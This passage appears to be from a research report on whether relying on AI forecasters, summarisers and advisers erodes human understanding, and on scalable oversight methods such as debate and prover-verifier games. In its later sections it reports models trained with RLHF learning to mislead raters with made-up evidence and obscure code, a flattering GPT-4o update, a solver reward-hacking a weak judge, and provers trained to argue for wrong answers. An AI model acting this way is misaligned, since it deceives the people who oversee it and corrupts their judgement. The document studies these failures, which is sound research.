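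Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks whether preemption should apply to AI systems that are more reliable than their users. He sees the appeal, but thinks that AI makes the familiar objections worse. Users impressed by a system's record may assume that it has already considered everything they know. The system may also shape what else they see, so that they rarely encounter a reason to doubt it. And a doctor who defers to an unexplained diagnosis gives up their own reasons without getting any in return. Lange adds that AI systems do not show the hesitation or self-doubt that might alert a user to a mistake. This is truer of a program that classifies X-rays than of today's language models, which often hedge and give reasons, though those reasons may not be what produced their answers.

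Lange's alternative is a total evidence view. Users should treat an AI system's answer as one reason among others, though often a very strong one. In practice, they should normally defer to a system that has proved itself, but hold back or reconsider if any of the following is true:

- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
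- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees;
- the user has an independent reason that the system may plausibly have missed.

This deals well with the 43 disagreements. Users look for something that makes this case different, rather than overruling the adviser merely because they disagree.

An organisation could monitor the first three conditions for its staff by keeping records of where the system has worked, what mistakes it makes, and when other sources contradict it. The last condition depends on the individual. A doctor may know that a patient has just come back from the tropics, but this is a reason to question the diagnosis only if the doctor knows which diseases people catch there. Following Lange's rule therefore requires independent understanding, which people lose by deferring if the paradox's second premise is true.

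Lange believes that his rule would limit the loss, because experts would have to stay alert for reasons not to defer. This seems optimistic, because if such a reason came up in one case out of fifty, the expert would still defer in the other forty-nine and be in much the same position as the operator in an automated plant. Lange thinks that few current AI systems easily qualify for deference. The closest are narrow ones, such as medical imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical tests. General assistants, which people consult about almost anything, have no clearly defined area of validity.

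### A track record in place of understanding

People trust chess engines because they win, and they might trust a forecaster because its predictions come true. If a good record is enough, people can use a tool safely without understanding the subject, and the third premise is false.

Koskinen (2023) writes in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that philosophers who study how scientists share knowledge largely agree that scientists must trust the colleagues whose work they depend on, and that they can trust only those who can answer for what they do. AI systems cannot answer for what they do, yet researchers in many fields now use systems whose workings nobody can follow. Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, replies with the example of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures. In his view, scientists need good evidence that the system is reliable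 for their intended use, and they need to trust the researchers who tested it, but they do not have to trust the system itself as they would trust a colleague.

Ortmann's reply changes the third premise more than it refutes it. The people who test a protein predictor must know, independently of the tool, how to determine a structure by experiment, which proteins make a fair test, and whether a new protein resembles those in the test. They do not have to know why the predictor gives a particular answer. Fewer people need this understanding than the premise suggests, and the scientists who use the predictions do not need it at all. It can also be knowledge of how to test answers rather than how to produce them.

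A track record is also useful only to the extent that past cases resemble the new one. *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science* (2025) uses the philosopher Duede's term "brute inductivism" for trusting a system only because it has done well so far, and warns that past success does not guarantee success in novel settings. Biologists can keep checking AlphaFold2's predictions against laboratory results, but nobody can check a forecaster's record on economies run mostly by AI, because none have existed. A warning of gradual disempowerment would depend on forecasts of that kind.

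Heidari and Mohseni maintain a version of the third premise even if AI is better than people at science. An accurate system might become less accurate in a new field, and it might not be pursuing human ends. To find out, people need a check that does not depend wholly on the systems being checked, and for now that requires people who understand the subject. Heidari and Mohseni accept that this reason would be weaker if people could confirm a system's reliability and aims in some other way. This would not affect their other reasons, which are that understanding is valuable in itself and that people who cannot contest a decision are not governing themselves. So better testing could in principle satisfy people who want only correct answers, but not those who object to being governed by conclusions they cannot dispute.

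### Whether this is ordinary forgetting

Communities lost understanding and carried on long before AI. Heidari and Mohseni reply that that understanding usually passed to other people. Their reply is strongest where AI both does the work and checks it.

Understanding comes in degrees, and no community has ever understood everything it uses, so they also ask whether a practice moves people towards or away from being able to explain and contest what they rely on. This helps to distinguish a one-time loss, such as officials becoming somewhat worse at forecasting and then staying at that level, from an erosion, in which each new group of officials understands less than the last.

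It is hard to tell whether reliance on AI is eroding human understanding. Heidari and Mohseni suggest tracking the gap between verified findings and understood ones as one indicator of how much a field depends on AI. But that gap can widen even while people understand more every year, if AI produces findings faster than people come to understand them. Showing erosion would require repeated tests of what people can do.

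### Whether anyone would notice

The fourth premise is that people do not notice the loss because they see the world through the tool. Forethought raises a similar concern, that a system could fail to track the truth without anyone being able to tell. It also thinks such problems can reinforce themselves, because people with poor tools for reasoning are worse at recognising better ones. Its examples include Scientology, which presents psychiatry's rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy, so that outside criticism strengthens the view among people who already accept it.

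Still, people can get information from outside the tool. They can see whether forecast events happen, and they can hear from people in other countries and communities, who use different sources and may see things differently. Forethought counts both among the limits on how distorted beliefs can become, though it expects AI to make both harder to access. People also learn to distrust bad sources and build better ones, but AI may change things faster than they can do this.

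Finnveden proposes more deliberate checks. Independent evaluators could measure how truthful AI systems are, and whether people answer questions about a subject better or worse after discussing related topics with one. Groups with opposing politics could each train their own truth-seeking AI and compare the results. A team could also make AI advisers as subtly misleading as possible and see whether the people they advised noticed. Finnveden thinks that if those people made terrible forecasts, everyone should assume that a deceptive AI could fool them too.

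An organisation can use these checks to test its tools and a week without AI to test its people. If it did both regularly, it would find out about most losses of skill, so the fourth premise, which describes what happens when nobody checks, would be false there. This weakens the case for outright self-defeat, because the worst outcome requires people to neglect tests that are neither difficult nor, for most organisations, very expensive. For forecasts about the distant future, however, events cannot yet show whether the tool is right, so organisations have to rely more on the other checks.

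### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how little a serious loss of skill might affect results. An AI tool answers 85 per cent of questions correctly. At first, its users catch and correct 40 per cent of its mistakes. After some years of relying on the tool, they catch and correct only 20 per cent, and their accuracy without it has fallen from 60 per cent to 50. The example assumes, for simplicity and in the users' favour, that they never overrule the tool when it is right.

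| Out of 100 questions | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's correct answers | 85 | 85 |
| Tool's mistakes | 15 | 15 |
| Mistakes that users correct | 6 | 3 |
| Correct answers with the tool | 91 | 88 |
| Correct answers without the tool | 60 | 50 |

Users lose half their ability to correct the tool, but accuracy falls only from 91 per cent to 88. That is still far above the 60 per cent they managed on their own before their skills declined, so anyone who looked only at results could miss the decline.

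These figures support only the weakest conclusion, that the tool has a drawback. They do not establish continuing erosion, because two measurements cannot show whether the catch rate will settle at 20 per cent or keep falling. They also do not show that the tool defeats its own purpose in terms of accuracy, because users would still get 85 answers right even if they stopped catching mistakes altogether, as long as the tool did not get worse.

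If the tool does get worse, the lost skill matters more. Suppose the world changes and the tool's accuracy falls to 75 per cent, while users still catch 20 per cent of its mistakes. They then correct 5 of its 25 mistakes per 100 questions, and combined accuracy is 80 per cent, down from the original 91. But users originally found 6 mistakes per 100 questions, so if they judge the tool only by the mistakes they find, it will seem to have improved slightly.

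This is an example of the fourth premise, and it comes close to self-defeat in the sense that matters most for tools of awareness. Users still get more answers right than they would alone, but the evidence they see suggests that the tool is getting better when it is getting worse. Scoring the tool's answers against events would reveal the change at once, but there are no events to score them against.

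The skilled users also had a larger margin of safety. With a catch rate of 40 per cent, they would do worse with the tool than the 60 per cent they once managed alone only if its accuracy fell below about 33 per cent. With a catch rate of 20 per cent, users would fall below that same 60 per cent once the tool's accuracy dropped below 50 per cent. In a sudden outage, the skilled users would drop from 91 per cent to 60, and the later users from 88 to 50.

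### If people will delegate anyway

So far the comparison has been with people who work without AI. But if AI takes over most of this work anyway, as Finnveden expects, the fair comparison is between good AI tools and worse ones. People who refuse a careful AI forecaster would then ask a general chatbot, or read articles that other people wrote with one, rather than go back to making their own forecasts.

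This makes it much harder to show that the tools defeat their own purpose. Suppose the alternative to the 85 per cent tool is right 75 per cent of the time, and users lose just as much skill with either. They end up with 88 correct answers out of 100 using the better tool and 80 using the worse one, so choosing the worse tool would lower their accuracy without preserving any more of their skill.

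But users may lose less skill with the less accurate tool, because obvious mistakes remind people to check for errors and give them practice in catching them. If users of the 75 per cent tool went on catching 40 per cent of its mistakes, they would get 85 answers right, only 3 fewer than with the better tool, and would keep their full ability to correct it. A tool that is merely better than today's chatbots could also keep people from adopting a much better one. Forethought warns that people may stay with the first systems they come to trust, even after better ones appear.

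The assumption that people will delegate anyway also applies to some people more than others. Someone wondering about next year's mortgage rates will probably ask whatever is on their phone, but a ministry can decide which forecasts its officials make themselves and how often they practise. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because they so rarely give their operators anything to do. A ministry that bought the more accurate forecaster would therefore have to spend more on keeping its officials in practice, even as the forecaster's results made that spending seem less worthwhile.

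## How far people can check AI forecasts, summaries and advice

When officials fall out of practice, how much their ministry loses depends partly on whether anyone can judge the AI system's work without being able to do it themselves. People can compare a forecast with what happens, and a summary with the original document. Advice is harder to check, because nobody sees what would have happened if they had decided differently.

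### Scoring a forecaster

The Brier score, the most common measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on each of ten days and it rains on seven, each wet day scores 0.09 and each dry day 0.49, for an average of 0.21. Someone who said 50 per cent every day would score 0.25, and someone who said 90 per cent before every wet day and 10 per cent before every dry one would score 0.01.

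A forecaster can be well calibrated and still be useless. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine 100 cardinals choosing a pope from among themselves. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about who is more likely to win. Another gives 10 per cent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5 per cent to each of the rest. The second forecaster is worse calibrated, since one in five of the 10 per cent forecasts came true, but is more informative and has a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better). A buyer told only that an AI forecaster is well calibrated therefore cannot tell whether its forecasts are useful.

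### Where AI forecasters stand

By late 2026 the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won the summer round by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. A gap of that size means the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability about a quarter of one per cent higher, in relative terms, than the bots did. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points, which means a probability about 22 per cent higher.

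AI forecasters vary widely, though. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points. Individual professionals took the top four places on a combined leaderboard and six of the top ten, compared with nine of the top ten the season before.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The cup is a forecasting contest open to people and machines, and other AI systems came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winning bot's developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the contest covers only about four months.

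A third comparison shows how much a forecast depends on the information the forecaster starts with. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. Half the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and forecasters can see the current price, which is itself a probability. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared the entries with that price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the unchanged price would have, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters and one AI system,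 from the start-up Cassi, came closest.

Dominus stresses that a forecast close to the market price does not prove copying. But a system that relies on market prices needs people or other systems to keep making their own judgements, and its score does not show how well it would forecast without them. ForecastBench's baseline models, tested without the price, did barely better than a forecaster who always predicts 50 per cent.

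### How many questions a track record takes

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and one is truly better by 0.02 in average Brier score. Suppose also that the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.15 divided by the square root of the number of questions. After 225 questions it is 0.01, so the gap of 0.02 is two standard errors, which is roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance.

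A ministry that scored 20 questions a year would need more than eleven years to reach that number. It would then have only about a 50 per cent chance of detecting the difference, because the measured gap would fall below the threshold by luck about half the time. It would need about 440 questions for an 80 per cent chance.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but often they are not. Paleka and colleagues point out that a single election can determine the answers to many questions about the following year. A system that treated one candidate's victory as certain would score very well if that candidate won and very badly otherwise, which gives it a better chance of topping a league table than a system that reported honest probabilities. The top system is therefore probably less good than it looks. The same applies to profits. The Hindustan Times reports that one developer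 turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That is impressive, but people heard about it because it was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

Testing a system on past events is much quicker than waiting for future ones, but the system must not have information about how those events turned out. Paleka and colleagues found this surprisingly hard to ensure. For example, a tester in 2025 might give a model a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. The model can infer that the answer is no, because the tester already knows the result and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Search engines can reveal later events more subtly, through how they rank older pages. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the results gave prominence to the city's virology institute,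 which became famous during the pandemic.

The best evidence comes from questions whose answers nobody knows yet, and collecting it is a job for institutions. A ministry can log each AI forecast before the event, put the same questions to its own officials, and compare both with a simple rule such as "nothing will change". That rule is harder to beat than it sounds. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, individual superforecasters and subject experts did not beat it on the first 38 questions to resolve, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

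Ordinary users ask too few questions to measure an AI's accuracy themselves, but they can check its forecasts for contradictions without waiting for the events. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) notes, for example, that the chance that women will hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035 and the chance that they will hold half or fewer must add up to 100 per cent, and that rewording a question should not change the answer. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) adds, among other rules, that if one event guarantees another, the first cannot be more likely than the second. A failed check proves that at least one answer is wrong, but passing proves little, since a forecaster who answered 50 per cent to every question would pass all of these checks.

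### Rare and distant events

A forecaster's track record is least informative about rare events, which include most catastrophes. If twenty unrelated dangers each have a 3 per cent chance of happening this year, one forecaster might say 3 per cent for each and another 1 per cent. The second forecaster gets a slightly better Brier score for each danger that does not happen. The chance that none of the twenty happens is 0.97 to the power of 20, or about 54 per cent, so the forecaster who understated every danger by two-thirds is more likely than not to end the year with the better record.

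*Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) examines the general problem of comparing forecasters who give ranges. If both ranges contain the outcome, the difference between the forecasters' scores depends only on the widths of the ranges, which were known beforehand. Only misses are informative, so ten thousand forecasts with ranges meant to hold 99 per cent of the time contain little more than a hundred useful cases. When misses are scarce, a standard statistical test tends to favour the less cautious forecaster, whichever is really better. Coelho compared models of stock-market losses over 250-day windows. Where the test significantly favoured the less cautious model, the remaining days contradicted the result 18.4 per cent of the time, against 6.9 per cent where it favoured the more cautious one.

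Averaging scores over a mixed set of questions hides the problem further. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, half the questions are coin tosses and half concern events with a 5 per cent chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses scores 0.125. Another who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the coin tosses gets a better (lower) score of about 0.1. A better scoring formula would not entirely solve this. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) cites a proof that no proper scoring rule (one that rewards honest probabilities) can distinguish the truth from a forecast that gets the extremes wrong.

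Judging forecasters only by whether they predicted the disasters that happened doesn't help either, because people who predict disaster every year will have predicted those too. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) warns that media attention to extreme events can favour less skilful forecasters for this reason.

Long-range forecasts are also hard to check because their outcomes are so far off. Forethought hopes that when parts of a long scenario come true or fail to, the record on those parts could inform trust in the rest. The 2022 tournament offers some evidence on this, because its participants also estimated the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. Their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views about those risks, so it could not settle their disagreement. Short-run skill may still be useful for long-range forecasting, since nobody knows yet who was right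 about 2100.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) provides more direct evidence about AI. It tested how well 28 language models could predict the development of simulated worlds in a strategy game. More capable models tended to be more accurate at the shortest forecast horizon (a correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy) but less accurate at the longest (−0.42). The same reversal appeared with American measles records from 1928 to 1962, where the correlation fell from 0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead to −0.41 for those twenty weeks ahead.

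The more capable models were better at spotting accelerating growth, so they predicted more of it, and their upper estimates were too high when the growth stopped. When growth was steady instead, the more capable models still forecast better, even if a crash followed. In the strategy game, Brier scores on yes-or-no questions did not reveal the failure, and more capable models scored better on long-range forecasts too.

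This does not mean that better models are worse at long-range forecasting in general. The effect did not appear with influenza, and telling the models that a series was about COVID-19 reversed it. But AI progress can fairly be described as accelerating growth that may or may not continue, and forecasters of every kind have struggled to predict it. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the results AI later achieved on four benchmarks, and subject experts gave 24.6 per cent. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, adds that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year. AI solved one in November. Some experts think these errors all come from a single mistake about the pace of AI. That would reflect less badly on forecasters,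 but it would still be as much of a problem for anyone who wants a warning of gradual disempowerment.

### A good probability without understanding

Suppose a forecaster with an excellent record tells the minister that there is a 30 per cent chance of electricity shortages. The minister can sensibly buy some extra gas. But the minister cannot tell from this number what the shortages depend on, and so still cannot answer the journalist who asks about reopening a power station.

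The minister could ask the forecaster the journalist's question about the chance of shortages if the station reopens in November. This is a conditional forecast, and AI systems have a weaker record on those. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested the AI systems of the time on such questions about a year earlier, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts the blog consulted thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. People learn how a situation works largely by asking what would change it, so AI is weaker on the questions that could teach them the most.

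An expert can also read the system's reasoning, which sometimes reveals a mistake before any score could. Merrill and colleagues describe a Claude model forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s. Its reasoning included the possibility that a currency reform would stabilise prices, but it then followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. An economist reading that reasoning would have seen the decisive possibility raised and then dropped. Someone who saw only the estimate would have needed to know a lot about Brazil to find it odd.

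### Checking a summary

A summary can mislead in three ways. A report might, for example, describe a twelve-week trial in which a drug reduced pain in 80 adults under 50, some of whom developed stomach trouble.

- A false statement might give the number of patients as 800.
- An omission might leave out the stomach trouble.
- A shift of emphasis might mention everything, but give the pain relief four sentences and the stomach trouble half of one.

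Anyone with the report can find the false statement by looking up the number. To find the omission, a reader has to read the report or already know what such reports usually contain. Two careful readers may disagree about whether the emphasis has shifted.

Many mistakes in AI summaries of science come from leaving out details that limit a claim. For example, a summary that says "the drug reduces pain" without giving the patients' ages or the length of the trial claims more than the trial supports. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models made broader claims than the originals, even when asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.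 Better models have appeared since, but this result is a reason not to assume that they avoid the problem. A model that writes more smoothly for a general reader may drop more of the qualifications that make a sentence clumsy.

Problems in news summaries are easier to see. For a study published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, serious sourcing problems such as missing or misleading attributions in 31 per cent, and major inaccuracies in 20 per cent. The sourcing problems matter most for checking, because an ordinary reader's main way to check an answer is to follow a link to the original. These figures describe the free assistants of mid-2025 and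 include problems that many readers would consider minor compared with an invented fact.

Checking a sample of claims is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a long briefing makes 200 factual claims, four of them wrong, and an official checks 20 at random. The chance of missing all four is

(180 × 179 × 178 × 177) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.65,

so the official has about a 35 per cent chance of finding even one. To raise this to 90 per cent, the official would have to check 87 claims. It would usually be better to check the few claims on which the decision depends, provided that the official knows which those are.

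The same check cannot find omissions, however many claims the official looks up, because it starts from what the summary contains. To find omissions, people have to start from the source. Before reading the AI summary, an official could list the ten points in the full report that matter most for the decision, then check how many appear in the summary. This takes the time that the summary was supposed to save, so a ministry could do it only for a sample of its reports. It also requires someone who can tell which points matter.

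An institution can also test a summary's emphasis, though only with many readers. It would give some the full report and others the summary, then ask both groups to make the same decision. If those who read the summary were consistently more willing to approve the drug, the summary would be biasing their judgement, even if every sentence in it were true.

### Advice that nobody can score

If an AI adviser recommends that a ministry buy extra gas in September and the winter passes without shortages, the ministry cannot rerun the winter to find out whether the extra gas prevented them. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute partly avoid this problem by using a computer strategy game, where they can load a saved game, change one thing, and see what difference it makes. It is still unclear how far skill at the game carries over to real policy.

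An institution that makes the same kind of decision hundreds of times can similarly test an AI's advice. An employment service, for example, could follow the advice in half its offices, chosen at random, and compare the results with those of the other half. For a one-off decision, the best option may be to have the adviser predict what will happen along the way. Forethought suggests this for its intelligence-analysis tool, whose theories about people's motives could generate predictions that events then confirm or refute. If an adviser recommends extra gas because imports will fall by November, officials can at least check in November whether imports fell.

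When people can't check advice directly, they have to judge it by the reasons that come with it. Experiments on whether this works have mostly been discouraging. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. When the model explained its answers, people relied more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. An inconsistent explanation was therefore more useful than a fluent one, because people could notice the inconsistency.

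Mark Steyvers and colleagues report in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that people generally overestimated how accurate a model's answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident, although the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's actual confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

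The most encouraging results come from tasks in which an explanation makes the answer quick to verify. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), had people solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. In difficult mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation let them check the route with little effort. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and often sensibly decide not to check. If so, explanations fail less because people are gullible than because most explanations do not make checking easier. Three paragraphs on why the ministry should buy gas are much harder to check than a route marked on a maze.

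An expert who has kept up their knowledge of the gas market is better placed than the minister and can check the same three paragraphs in a few minutes.

### Training on approval

Developers have often trained language models by having people rate the models' answers and rewarding the ones people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the raters cannot tell whether an answer is right, this rewards answers that merely seem right. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people three to ten minutes to judge either a model's answers to questions about a long text or programs it had written. After the model was trained with RLHF, people approved its work more often, but the work was not correct more often. People also accepted incorrect work more often, by about 24 percentage points for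 the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

Nobody had told the model to mislead anyone. On the reading questions it learned to pick out or make up supporting evidence, and on the programming tasks it wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests people were likely to try. The people in the experiment had a time limit and would have caught more errors with an afternoon to spare, but a busy official reading a briefing is also short of time.

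A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Developers have since relied more on rewards that do not depend on anyone's impression, such as whether a program passes its tests. These rewards remove the incentive to be merely convincing, but only for tasks where such a test exists.

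### Where answers are cheap to check

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei generalized this into what he called verifier's law: the easier it is to verify answers to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A developer can run a program thousands of times a day or put a formal proof through a proof checker, and reward the AI for whatever works. Developers have no comparable way to find out whether a constitution will hold for fifty years. Wei's claim resembles Christiano's earlier worry about goals that are hard to measure. If Wei is right, AI will advance fastest in building technology and more slowly in judging what that technology will do to society.

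AI advice can be made easier to check. For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), 262 physicians wrote detailed criteria for judging a model's answers in 5,000 health conversations, which made the quality of medical advice much easier to score. These scores show whether an answer meets the physicians' criteria, but not whether patients who follow it get better. Writing the criteria also requires people who understand medicine independently of the model.

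Another reply is that skill carries over from tasks that are easy to check to those that are not. Forecasting partly supports this. Paleka and colleagues noted in 2025 that the best AI forecasters relied mostly on general-purpose language models, with no special training in forecasting. As those models improved, bots have since matched professionals. But skill does not always carry over. AI systems that had become good at ordinary forecasts were still noticeably worse at conditional ones, and in the measles records, better models were more accurate two weeks ahead but less accurate twenty weeks ahead.

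It is also possible that AI is improving just as fast at hard-to-check tasks and nobody can tell. Verifier's law is partly a claim about what people can measure, so slow progress and undetected progress would look much the same. Either way, users of epistemic tools would have no good grounds for trusting them on those questions, though they would have plenty of experience of the tools being right about other things. After a few years, a ministry could have hundreds of scored forecasts of gas prices and electricity demand, but none on whether its own officials still had any real influence over energy policy.

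## Using AI to check AI

A ministry that cannot judge an AI system's advice might ask a second AI system to check it. Then someone has to decide whether to trust the second system, and asking a third only postpones that decision. Philosophers call a chain like this a regress. It does no harm if it ends in something people have other grounds to trust, and there are four main candidates:

- Events can show that the first system was right, as they do for short-range forecasts.
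- A proof-checking program can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises. Specialists can inspect the program, but it works only on claims that someone can write in a formal language.
- Someone can break an argument into steps small enough for a person to judge.
- Several sources can agree. This is good evidence only if they would not all make the same mistake.

A ministry can rarely check an AI's answers to its hardest questions against events or by formal proof, because the events are decades away or nobody can state the question formally. Most methods for checking AI with AI therefore try to break the reasoning into small steps, provide independent sources, or both.

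### Debate

In 2018 the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that people could supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves by having two such systems debate. Each system defends a different answer and attacks the other's arguments over several rounds. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, then picks the winner. The judge does not have to check everything, because each system can win by pointing out the weakest part of the other's case. For example, if one system's case for buying extra gas depends on a storage figure from the wrong month, the other can point out the error, and an official can check that one number instead of a forty-page briefing.

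*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the participants started with a false belief about their topic. In the basic version, participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true, accuracy did not improve (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after).

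An earlier experiment, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half of them were sceptical of mainstream science on the subject. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after AI debates, but fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent, after sessions with a single AI adviser. The single adviser did the most damage when it argued against people who were already right, about half of whom gave up the right answer. Among the sceptics, debate's advantage over the single adviser was too small to distinguish from chance.

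The debaters in the COVID-19 experiment could quote from scientific sources, which may have helped. Carro and colleagues summarize earlier research in which short debates in 2022 did not make judges more accurate, while experiments in 2023 and 2024 had better results when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently outperform letting judges answer alone.

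Both recent experiments compared debate with an adviser that argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Most people would stop using an adviser like that. If an adviser is right 95 per cent of the time, an official who accepts all its answers will do much better than a judge who is right 70 per cent of the time after a debate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that it is hard to help people judge an AI system they know is usually right. Debate therefore looks more promising for checking answers that people already have some reason to doubt than for routinely checking everything.

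Judges also respond to how debaters argue. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, faulty logic, extra length or an early framing of the case to sway the judge, while the evidence in the story stayed the same. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the figure may be too high for ordinary debates. But training a debater to win would similarly select for whatever sways judges.

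*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes an AI system that learned to solve mathematics problems by trying to convince a weaker AI judge. Without an opponent, it won the judge's approval more and more often while its answers got worse. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic, 72.6 without it, and 77.3 when trained on the correct answers. In early trials, however, the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. The judge ruled only on the final answer, so a solver could win with a correct answer and bad reasoning.

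Replacing human judges with AI would make debate much cheaper, but results so far are mixed. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of four kinds of oversight in which debate did best for a given gap in ability. Every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger, and each supervisor in a long chain of AI supervisors would need to be reliable despite that decline.

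### Reasoning that a weaker checker can follow

Instead of adding an opponent, developers can train an AI system to write solutions that are easier to check. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, build on a method that works roughly as follows:

1. A strong AI system, the prover, solves problems and writes out its reasoning. Part of the time, its task is to argue convincingly for a wrong answer.
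2. A weaker system, the verifier, learns to tell the right solutions from the wrong ones.
3. The prover practises convincing the improved verifier in both roles, and the cycle repeats.

If training succeeds completely, the verifier accepts all of the prover's correct solutions and rejects every argument for a wrong answer. Training the verifier requires problems with known answers, so developers have to hope that the prover's writing will also be clear on problems whose answers are unknown.

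In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues tried this on school mathematics. Their prover solved 60 per cent of the problems, compared with 80 per cent for a system trained only to be correct, a loss they called a legibility tax. As the prover's training went on, people with limited time got better at checking the honest solutions but worse at checking the deceptive ones.

Kim and Lee try to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two systems. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution to make it easier to check while keeping the same answer. Training discourages the second system from making the solver's wrong answers look convincing. With small models, the rewritten solutions were right 56.9 per cent of the time, almost the same as the solver's 57.0 per cent, compared with 22.3 per cent for a version of the original method. Kim and Lee did not test whether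 people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

A rewritten solution need not describe how the solver reached its answer. That would matter to someone trying to find out what the solver was aiming at, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right, since an argument's soundness doesn't depend on where it came from.

### Tracing claims to their sources

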